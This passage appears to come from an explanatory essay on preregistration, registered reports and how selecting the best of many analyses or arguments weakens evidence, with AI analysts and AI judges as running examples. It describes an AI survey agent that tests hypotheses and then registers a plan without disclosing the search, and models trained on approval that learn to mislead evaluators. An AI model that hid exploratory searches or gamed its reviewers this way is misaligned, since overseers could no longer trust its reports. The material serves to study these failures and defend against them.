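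| Exclusions | Anyone who leaves a question used in the analysis blank. People on migraine medication stay in. |
| Sample size | Three times as many usable respondents as in the first survey. Nobody analyses any answers before then. |
| Analysis | One logistic regression (a model for yes-or-no outcomes), adjusted for age, sex, sleep and income, with a two-sided test at 0.05. The attached script does all of this. |
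| Verdict | If p is 0.05 or less and skippers have more migraines, the service reports that the link held up. After any other result, it reports that the link did not. |
| Limits | The test cannot show whether skipping breakfast causes migraines or migraines cause missed breakfasts. |

The service can write and debug the script on the first survey, since the agent has already used those answers and they can't serve as a fresh test. The sample is large enough to detect a link half as strong as the first survey suggested. Fixing the criteria for the verdict in advance matters as much as fixing the regression, because Claude Code changed its verdicts on immigration when its numbers had hardly changed.

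### When the study departs from the plan

Researchers can have innocent reasons for deviating from their plans. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* mentions unforeseen events, mistakes, missing detail and false assumptions, and notes that a deviation can improve a study. Readers need to know about any deviation so they can still judge how easily the hypothesis could have failed.

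Claesen and colleagues give good examples of disclosure. One team had planned to stop at 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and reported both numbers. Another excluded eight participants under a rule in its plan and four more who had clearly ignored the instructions. It listed the two groups separately and reported that including the four changed none of the results.

The health service could do the same by reporting what the plan said, what it did instead, why, and what the original analysis would have shown. It should also say whether it had seen any results when it made the change. If a software fault wiped out the answers about sleep and the service dropped sleep from the model before looking at the migraine results, those results cannot have influenced the decision. If the planned test gave p = 0.08 and someone then proposed leaving out people on medication, the service could still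 publish the new analysis, labelled as exploratory and next to the 0.08.

Few early preregistered studies followed their plans completely or disclosed every deviation. Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017, which included 38 plans. They set aside 11 plans because the final version was unclear or lacked one of the six items. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 had at least one deviation that was not fully disclosed, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or the exclusions (12).

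The 24 teams weren't necessarily p-hacking, because the raters counted any clear discrepancy, including copying errors, although they gave authors the benefit of the doubt where a plan was vague. The teams were also early adopters at a single journal, and nobody had reviewed their plans. But the autism review found a similar problem, with only four manuscripts (28% of its sample) either following the plan or disclosing every change. A badge shows that a plan exists, but readers have to check the plan itself to see whether the authors followed it.

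### Hypothesising after the results are known

The social psychologist Norbert Kerr (1998) coined the term *HARKing*, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". It means presenting a hypothesis that came from the data as if it had come first. The survey agent would be HARKing if it opened its report by discussing blood sugar, predicted that people who skip breakfast have more migraines, and then presented p = 0.001 as confirmation.

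Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, explain why researchers are tempted to follow the psychologist Daryl Bem's advice and rewrite their hypotheses to "predict" what they found. Prestigious journals want confirmed hypotheses, but results often differ from what researchers expected. De Groot, who wanted inference reserved for testing hypotheses, called passing off exploration as testing "a serious offense against the social ethics of science".

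A dated plan prevents this for the hypothesis it contains. Researchers may still explore the same data and report what they find, as long as they say which results came from the plan.

### Acceptance before results

With an ordinary preregistration, editors see the results before they decide whether to publish, so they can still favour positive findings. Under the *registered report* format, they make this decision before seeing the results. As Chambers and Tzavella describe it, researchers first submit their question, theory, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, and reviewers can ask for changes while changes are still possible. If the editors approve, they grant in-principle acceptance, which commits the journal to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the protocol and interpret the results sensibly.

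The authors then collect the data and submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether it kept to the protocol and whether the conclusions follow, but may not reopen the argument about theory or methods. *Practical routes to preregistration* adds that later changes to the protocol must be minor and need the editor's approval.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed something similar in 1966, and the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published registered reports for 17 years from 1976, but mainstream science did not notice. The modern version began at the journals *Cortex* and *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, and over 300 journals now offer it. If the health service submitted its plan this way, a failure to confirm the breakfast link would be as likely to be published as a success.

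### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Medicine adopted registration earlier than psychology, so trials from before and after the change can be compared. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) checked whether 55 large heart disease trials of drugs and supplements, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, had shown a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) had shown a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published in 2000 or later. All of the later trials had registered with the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publishing, and none of the earlier ones had.

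Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the outcome after seeing the results, about half could have claimed success, not far below the earlier rate of 57%. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not say which outcome was primary.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop. The earlier and later trials used placebos about equally often (60% and 64%), so tougher comparisons do not account for it. Industry support was very common among the later trials, which should have favoured positive results. However, ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more involved in designing trials. With so few trials and so much changing around 2000, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration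 caused the drop.

Part of the difference may come from what the trials measured. Sixteen of the earlier trials had a primary outcome other than illness or death, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is usually easier to change, but only four of the later ones did. This can't explain all of the difference, because among the remaining trials 7 of 14 earlier ones and 1 of 21 later ones showed a benefit. Registration also can't have guided the design of 18 of the 25 later trials, because they received their first funding before the registry opened in 2000 and so must have registered after the work had begun. It may still have stopped investigators from switching outcomes at the end.

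### Registered reports against ordinary papers

The gap is even wider in psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The 96% rate is hard to believe. Even if all those hypotheses had been true and every study had 80% power, only 80% would have succeeded. Counting partial support as support raises the figure a little, but some selection of results or papers almost certainly occurred. A rate of 44% is about what we would expect if half of the hypotheses were true and the studies had 80% power (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425).

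Selection may not explain the whole gap. Chambers and Tzavella note that authors may test riskier hypotheses when they know a journal will publish their work whatever the result, and that the format may attract unusually careful researchers. In ordinary papers, authors may also put their successful hypothesis first. Most of the registered reports came from journals that supplied none of the ordinary papers.

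O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, dealt with some of these problems by matching each of 170 registered reports to two ordinary papers from the same journal and period and coding every hypothesis. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had at least partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary paper. The gap is smaller than Scheel's but still large. However, the coders knew which kind of paper they were reading, and the matching couldn't ensure that the hypotheses were equally risky.

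Filing a plan without advance acceptance may achieve much less than a registered report. Among 193 psychology studies with a preregistration badge or prize, 69% of the results were positive, compared with 68% in 193 related studies without preregistration. The preregistered studies had larger samples, which could have hidden some benefit by detecting more real effects, but adjusting for sample size made no difference. If the preregistered studies often departed from their plans, as those Claesen examined did, that would help explain the result. The result also suggests that much of the benefit of registered reports comes from reviewing the plan and accepting the paper early.

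### Whether the plan matters if the theory is good

Some critics think that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued that a plan cannot rescue a vague theory, and that a precise theory makes a plan unnecessary because anyone can work out its predictions at any time. Peirce could have registered his digit property before looking up five more poets. Haeffel (2022), in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning*, considers preregistration and similar reforms necessary but not enough. Even if every finding in psychology could be replicated, he writes, the field might only be accumulating unconnected results.

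Mark Rubin, who also disputes that p-hacking always raises error rates, has a different objection. He argues that readers don't need to know what the researchers originally planned if they can examine the reasoning behind the hypothesis, the data and the code, and can see whether the conclusion holds up under other analyses.

Defenders of preregistration concede part of this. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who had measured how quickly small liberties in research produce false positives, wrote in 2021 that preregistration, like random assignment, is "neither necessary nor sufficient for credible science". Daniël Lakens, one of Scheel's co-authors, defends it on narrower grounds. He thinks its purpose is to let other people judge how severe a test was, in Mayo's sense, and a test can be severe even if the hypothesis is dull.

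The critics are right about the quality of theories, because fixing a hypothesis in advance doesn't make it more plausible. Their claim that good theory makes plans redundant is true only when the theory determines the analysis. The blood-sugar hypothesis doesn't specify how many missed breakfasts count as skipping, or whether to adjust for sleep. Rubin's alternative works for whatever readers can inspect, but they can't tell from open data and code which analysis the authors would have chosen if the answers had been different. A plan fixes that choice if the authors wrote it before they saw the answers.

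### Plans for data that already exist

Preregistration fails when an AI analyst has already tested the data. An agent given the first survey can run its 1,000 tests in the morning, pick the link between breakfast and migraine, and register a careful plan for exactly that specification before lunch. In the afternoon it runs the registered analysis and gets p = 0.001. The timestamp is genuine and the plan predates the reported run, but the registry has no record of the morning's tests.

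People could always explore existing data before registering a plan, but it took them days or weeks, and colleagues were likely to notice. An agent can do it in minutes, and in a long project it may register a plan after an exploratory phase that nobody asked it to mention. An agent can also file a separate plan for each of the 200 associations. The ten or so that succeeded by luck would each look flawless on its own.

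Registries have some defences against someone who files many plans and reports only one. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, but 200 plans about different habits and complaints are not duplicates. The Open Science Framework eventually makes every plan public, but readers would have to search for the 199 that went unreported.

A plan for data that already exist is therefore about as credible as the evidence that the analyst had no access to them. The health service can provide that evidence by filing its plan before the second survey begins. Sargsyan's system uses software in place of a plan. A program writes the testing code before the language model writes anything, and assigns each hypothesis its own validation records, so the model cannot swap the test for a more favourable one. This protection is incomplete when the data are public. The wine measurements in Sargsyan's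 trial come with a common software library, so a model could reconstruct the hidden records without opening the hidden file.

### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) addresses a related problem that arises when researchers use a language model to measure something. For example, a researcher might ask a model to read people's food diaries and judge whether they ate less after an intervention. If the first prompt shows no effect, the researcher can reword it, change the output format or the randomness setting, and run it again. Filing a plan in advance cannot prevent this, because the model is always available and the researcher can try everything before filing.

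One proposed solution is to commit to running the analysis on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher settles the procedure on current models, files a plan that specifies which future models are eligible, and then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. The plan contains the exact prompts and settings, the definition of a valid answer, and the rate of invalid answers at which the researcher will give up on a model and move to the next. The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. Otherwise the researcher could find a reason to skip a model that gave disappointing results.

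Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as human or AI-written. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so presumably none were AI-written. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Nobody had intervened between the two days, and the later day had fewer calories about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

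They used 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 11 configurations that varied the wording, the worked examples, the settings and the number of items per prompt. Small changes could affect the results a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time and 13% when given them in batches of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the next model released, classified none as AI-written with the same batched prompt.

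For every hack, Thomas and colleagues checked whether the same configuration worked on the next model that gave valid answers. It failed in 17 of 23 cases on the reviews (73.9%) and in 32 of 44 on the diaries (72.7%). The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 54% to 88% and 58% to 84%. When they simulated a researcher who registered whichever configuration had worked best on the latest model or most often on past ones, the protection fell somewhat but stayed at 60% or above. Real effects, which they created by resampling the diaries, appeared on the next model about as often as on a second run of the same model.

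Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They filed a plan on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, xAI's Grok 4.20, appeared six days later. Seven configurations had worked on GPT 5.4, the model released just before the plan, and six of them failed on Grok. Using GPT 5.4 was a deviation, which they disclose, because it came out too late to be on the plan's list of pilot models. The deviation didn't make their result look stronger, since all five hacks that succeeded on the previous release, GPT 5.3 Chat, would have failed.

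### How much the next model protects

Interpreting the blocked shares requires knowing how often any configuration works. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of the 184 valid combinations of model and configuration (24%) crossed the threshold. Configurations that had already worked on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time, so tuning gave the researcher almost no advantage, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. On the reviews, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% of those that had worked on the previous model, so some of the advantage remained.

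Most of the diary hacks were also too weak to pass a significance test. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test at 0.05 requires the later day to win at least 59% of the time, and only two of the 184 combinations reached that. If each judgement were a coin toss, the later day would win 53% or more of the pairs in about 31% of combinations. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold of 53% so that they could detect small shifts. Their study therefore shows that small biases often fail to carry over, but it provides much less evidence about hacks strong enough to reach p < 0.05.

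Waiting for a newer model without filing a plan would not help, because four of the six models released after the plan could still be hacked by at least one configuration. Filing many plans would also defeat the protocol. If each tuned configuration independently has a 27% chance of surviving, a researcher who privately registers five has about an 80% chance that at least one does. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues rely on the registries' rules against duplicates and suggest a public registry of all such plans. The protocol also can't catch errors that models share, for example if they all underestimated the calories in home-cooked food. Both tasks were yes-or-no judgements on 100 items, so it is unclear how well the results apply to longer answers or other kinds of analysis.

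The rule does little for a search like the survey agent's, which chose among hypotheses and regressions, because a newer model running the same script on the same answers would get the same p = 0.001. The rule would help if a language model had read respondents' descriptions of their headaches and decided which were migraines. The health service could then register the prompt with the rest of its plan and wait for the next model release. In the period that Thomas and colleagues studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

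## Judging an AI system's best argument out of many

Many conclusions rest on an argument and have no p-value. For example, an AI system might suggest a diagnosis and explain why the symptoms fit, recommend one pump design over another, or write a research paper. A reviewer who approves or rejects such an argument is carrying out a test. We can't apply a Bonferroni correction to the argument, but we can calculate how much searching through many arguments for the best one weakens the test.

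### One approval in up to thirty attempts

Suppose a hospital's AI system proposes that a patient's anaemia comes from coeliac disease, a reaction to gluten that damages the gut. A reviewer, who could be a doctor or another AI model, reads the system's argument and passes or rejects it. In past cases, this reviewer passed 90% of arguments for true claims and 10% of arguments for false ones. If the system writes only one argument and it passes, the odds that the diagnosis is right are multiplied by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a 20% chance of being right becomes 69%.

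Now suppose the system may write up to 30 arguments, stopping when one passes, and the doctor in charge sees only that one. If the diagnosis is false, all 30 arguments fail with probability 0.9^30 = 0.04, so one passes 96% of the time. If the diagnosis is true, one almost always passes. The approval therefore multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is true by only 1/0.96 = 1.04, which raises its probability from 20% to 21%, even if the argument is word for word the one that would have passed on a single attempt.

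| Attempts allowed | False claim gets through | Approval multiplies the odds by | A 20% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 57% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 38% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 28% |
| 30 | 96% | 1.04 | 21% |

These figures apply to a doctor who knows the limit but not how many attempts the system used. If the doctor learns that the first 29 arguments were rejected, the diagnosis becomes much less likely. A rejection is nine times as likely for a false claim as for a true one, so each rejection divides the odds that the diagnosis is correct by 9. The one pass multiplies them by 9, so 29 rejections followed by a pass divide the odds by 9^28.

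The system could instead write a fixed number of arguments and report every verdict. With five arguments, an average of 4.5 would pass if the diagnosis were true and 0.5 if it were false. Four passes and one failure would multiply the odds that the diagnosis is true by 9^3 = 729. So extra attempts strengthen the evidence unless the doctor sees only a pass, in which case they weaken it.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake every time

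The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent once we know whether the diagnosis is true, so the verdict on one argument doesn't help predict the verdict on the next. This is rarely quite right, because reviewers' opinions of the claims also affect their verdicts.

Suppose the reviewer knows enough to reject every argument for half of all false diagnoses, and approves 20% of the arguments for the other half. The average approval rate for false diagnoses is still 10%. With 30 attempts, the system never wins approval for a diagnosis in the first half and nearly always does for one in the second, so an approval multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is correct by about 2 instead of 1.04. In the extreme case, the reviewer ignores the argument and judges only the diagnosis, so all 30 verdicts are the same and the factor stays at 9 however many attempts the system makes.

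Dependence also makes failures weaker evidence against a diagnosis. Suppose the reviewer does not understand one in ten true diagnoses and passes only 10% of the arguments for them, the same rate as for false ones. It passes about 99% of the arguments for the other true diagnoses, which keeps the average at 90%. A record of 29 failures and one pass then means that the diagnosis is almost certainly either false or a true one the reviewer does not understand. This record divides the odds that the diagnosis is true by about 10, which is still substantial evidence against it but far from conclusive.

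The 90% and 10% are also generous. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers passed 86% of reports and human reviewers passed 78%, including most of those on each side. Approval from such reviewers is weak evidence even if the argument was not picked from many.

### What the system selected for

Searching for an argument that passes a test weakens that test as evidence. Suppose an AI system writes 30 arguments for coeliac disease, checks each against the patient's records, discards any that misstate a blood result, and sends the first survivor to a reviewer. The 30 attempts make the records check easy to pass, but the reviewer reads only one argument, so approval still multiplies the odds by about 9, as long as the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to what the records check selects for.

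Selection can improve the conclusion if the criterion is tied to the truth. An engineer's system could simulate 30 pump designs and recommend the one that uses the least energy. That design's measured advantage is probably exaggerated, as the best score out of many usually is, but the design will tend to be better than one picked at random. If the system had instead started with one design and kept rewriting the case for it until the engineer's manager approved, the pump would be no better.

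Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured the gap between how often an AI judge approves answers and how often they are correct. A small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems. The same model then read each problem and program and judged whether the program was correct. Hidden unit tests, which run a program and check its output, determined whether it actually was. For a single program, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true pass rate. When the judge chose its favourite of 16, the gap grew to 59 points. The chosen programs passed the tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for a single program, so selection raised approval much more than correctness.

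The same figures show that the judge's verdicts were somewhat dependent on each other. The judge approved about 47% of single programs, so if its verdicts had been independent, it would almost certainly have approved at least one of the 16 programs for any given problem. It did so for only about 88% of the problems.

Using a different judge for the final review helps only partly. When Zhou had three models judge the incorrect programs, all three accepted the same 16% of them, 2.4 times the share that independent errors would produce. An argument chosen because one model rated it highly is therefore more likely than usual to get a high rating from another.

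### Judges that look accurate

A judge can agree well with the truth overall and still be poor at choosing among candidates. In Landesberg (2026), *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many developers would consider good enough. But choosing the answer with the highest score gave only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given over a random one.

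Most of the agreement came from differences between questions. Every model answered some questions well and others badly, and GPT-5 could tell these questions apart. It was much worse at telling apart answers to the same question, and it gave two-thirds of the pairs identical scores. Asking it directly which of two answers was better raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs, although the gain was less dependable with four answers to choose from.

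*Time to REFLECT* (2026) similarly found that judges of AI research agents were less reliable at picking the one sound research run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than at comparing it with a single flawed run. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since a random guess is right half the time with two candidates and at most a fifth of the time with five or more. The drop was largest when judges compared long records of what each agent had done, which are the evidence a careful reader would want to use.

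All of these judges were models, and the evidence about human judges is less direct. Zhou cites Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training a language model on human approval taught it to mislead human evaluators.

### Selection during training

Training on approval is also a search, and the log of a later session doesn't record it. In another of Zhou's experiments, a model answered school arithmetic problems, judged its own answers, and was trained to prefer the ones it had approved. Zhou made it answer without reasoning step by step, which kept its accuracy near 20% throughout. Over two rounds of training, the judge's overall approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, and its approval rate for wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%.

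Training selected for answers this judge approves, so the judge's approval of even a single answer from the trained model is much weaker evidence of correctness than it was before training. When Zhou trained the model on correctness instead, the judge's approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose slightly.

The judge's approval rate can exceed the true success rate by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so this inflation can be greatest on questions that the system usually gets wrong. When the model reasoned step by step and was right about 84% of the time, the gap between the two rates after training was only 9 percentage points.

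Zhou also found that telling the judge to recompute the answer before deciding hardly helped, and it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only about 1%, even though it could see the answer it was judging throughout. This method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On the programming task, it reduced the gap for a larger judge from 38 points to 23 but slightly increased it for the small one. A doctor could do the same by writing down a diagnosis before reading the system's case for coeliac disease, although Zhou tested only models.

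### Thirty-seven manuscripts, three submissions

The AI Scientist-v2, developed by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with university researchers, proposes research ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated but not which ones. One manuscript received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The developers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

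In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), an AI system produced 161 ideas, and its developers picked three. Those three led to 30 experimental attempts and 37 finished manuscripts, from which the developers submitted one per idea. The successful submission was chosen from 24 manuscripts, and the two unsuccessful ones from 7 and 6. Three cases are too few to show that the larger group made the difference, but we would expect this pattern if selection helped.

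The two accounts describe the selection differently. The 2025 report says the developers chose the best manuscript for each idea by its coherence and scientific quality. The 2026 paper says they checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and matched the idea, and whether the formatting was clean. Checking the code helps establish whether a manuscript's claims are true, while checking coherence and formatting is closer to predicting what reviewers will like.

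The acceptance shows that the system can produce a manuscript that passes review at this workshop without anyone editing the text. The developers say they wanted to find out whether it could do this, "and not what fraction of the time it can do so". As they point out, the successful manuscript would have existed even if they had not filtered the rest, but someone who runs the system once gets an unselected manuscript, not one of the three chosen for review from 37. Since nobody reviewed the other 34, the share that would have passed could be anything from 1 in 37 to 35 in 37.

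The workshop's bar was also low. It accepts about 70% of submissions, so three typical submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would get in on average. Peer review is inconsistent even at a stricter venue. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Yamada and colleagues, one committee accepted 48% of the papers the other had accepted and 17% of those it had rejected. A paper accepted by one committee was therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be accepted by the other as a paper the first had rejected, but agreement between committees does not establish that a paper is correct.

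The developers found a more serious problem in the code behind the successful manuscript. About 57% of the test data overlapped with the training data, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers had mainly criticised other things, such as the weak justification for the method and the narrow range of experiments.

Du and Chung came closer to measuring what a user could expect from one run, because they averaged all their runs of the AI Scientist-v2. They ran it three times with each of three underlying models on each of three research questions. Depending on the model, it recovered an average of 14.4% to 20.6% of the findings in published papers that they had withheld from it. Their own system, Station, recovered 62.7%. Rediscovering findings is a different task from getting a paper accepted, and Du and Chung had an interest in their own system doing better.

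### Showing readers the alternatives

A reader who knows that a system made 29 other attempts still doesn't know what they contained. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested whether people judge an analysis differently when they can see other analyses. They gave 48 people with some knowledge of statistics two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the relative size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. The researchers had nine defensible analyses of each question, with results ranging from negative to positive.

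On one question, each participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or the lowest result. On the other, they saw either three analyses (the lowest, the middle and the highest) or all nine. Participants gave their best estimate before and after, and the researchers calculated how much weight they had put on an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed result − initial estimate).

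A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the result, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Seeing several analyses lowered the weight by 0.28, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 0.41. Participants' final estimates were also closer to the median of the nine results, though this effect was less certain. They spent over two minutes longer on the task and found it harder. Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference.

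Advising people to consider alternatives is unlikely to achieve the same thing. When the researchers asked participants what they would do next, only six suggested a specific alternative model or variable to adjust for. One said they would try a different approach but did not know what it would involve.

Seeing the disagreement did not make people much less certain. The range of values participants considered plausible widened only slightly, and the researchers estimated a 74% probability that it widened at all. This is surprising because the analyses participants saw disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. Some participants looked for a single correct analysis, and one chose the analysis closest to what they already believed.

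The study was small, and most participants came through one university. The researchers disclose that they departed from their preregistered plan by dropping some extreme weights. The single analysis was always an extreme one, so the benefit would probably have been smaller if the system had reported a typical result. The three alternatives were chosen fairly, but a system that picks which rejected arguments to display could show three weak ones to make the one it reports look better.

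### What to ask

The reader of an argument selected from many should ask whoever runs the system how many attempts there were, what happened to the failures, how the winner was chosen, and what would have been reported if things had gone differently. The reader should also check the answers against the system's records. Asking the model that wrote the argument usually doesn't help, because in best-of-N selection the system generates each candidate separately, without information about the others.

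| Question | Why it matters | What the logs can show |
|---|---|---|
| How many arguments did the system write, and how many could it have written? | The limit determines how much an approval is worth. | The number in each recorded session, but not attempts in other sessions or on other accounts |
| What happened to the failures? | Each rejection is evidence against the claim. | The text and verdict of each one, if the software kept them |
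| What rule picked the winner? | Selecting by approval weakens the approval, while selecting by an independent check may not. | The scoring instructions and the scores, but not a person's reasons for choosing |
| What would the system have reported otherwise? | A system that would have defended the claim whatever the evidence gives no reason to believe it. | Very little, unless someone reruns the system |

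A developer's recollection of a search needs checking too. Yamada and colleagues reported in 2025 that the AI Scientist-v2 generated about forty ideas for the workshop, but the 2026 paper gives 161. The difference does not affect the number of manuscripts, but it shows why a count from the logs is better than a description.

Some developers disclose how many ideas they tried. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) says that its developers tried about ten for each baseline paper to get one that succeeded. Human reviewers removed some of the ideas, and others did not beat the baseline. A reader can consider this number when judging the successful idea, though trying ten ideas is not equivalent to making ten attempts at the same claim.

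Reading all the failures may take too long, but a doctor could read three of the 29 rejected arguments, chosen at random. If they failed because of clumsy wording, their failure is little evidence about the diagnosis. If they failed because the patient's iron levels do not fit coeliac disease, the doctor should check whether the winning argument accounts for those levels or leaves them out. An automated reviewer could read everything. Yamada and colleagues built one that reviews only the finished paper, to match how human reviewers work, and they suggest giving it the experiment logs too.

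To answer the last question, the hospital could give a fresh copy of the system the same case and the same 30 attempts, but ask it to argue that the anaemia has another cause. If the reviewer also approves one of those arguments, the doctor learns almost nothing from its approval of the first. The hospital could then change the patient's antibody test result from positive to negative and run the original request again. If the system still produces an argument for coeliac disease that the reviewer approves, the diagnosis did not depend on the test.

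Neither experiment shows whether the developer trained the system on the approval of similar reviewers, so the hospital would have to ask. It could check the effect by measuring how often its reviewer approves the system's arguments in cases where a biopsy later showed that the diagnosis was wrong. If that rate is 60% instead of 10%, even a single approved argument multiplies the odds that the diagnosis is right by at most 1.7.
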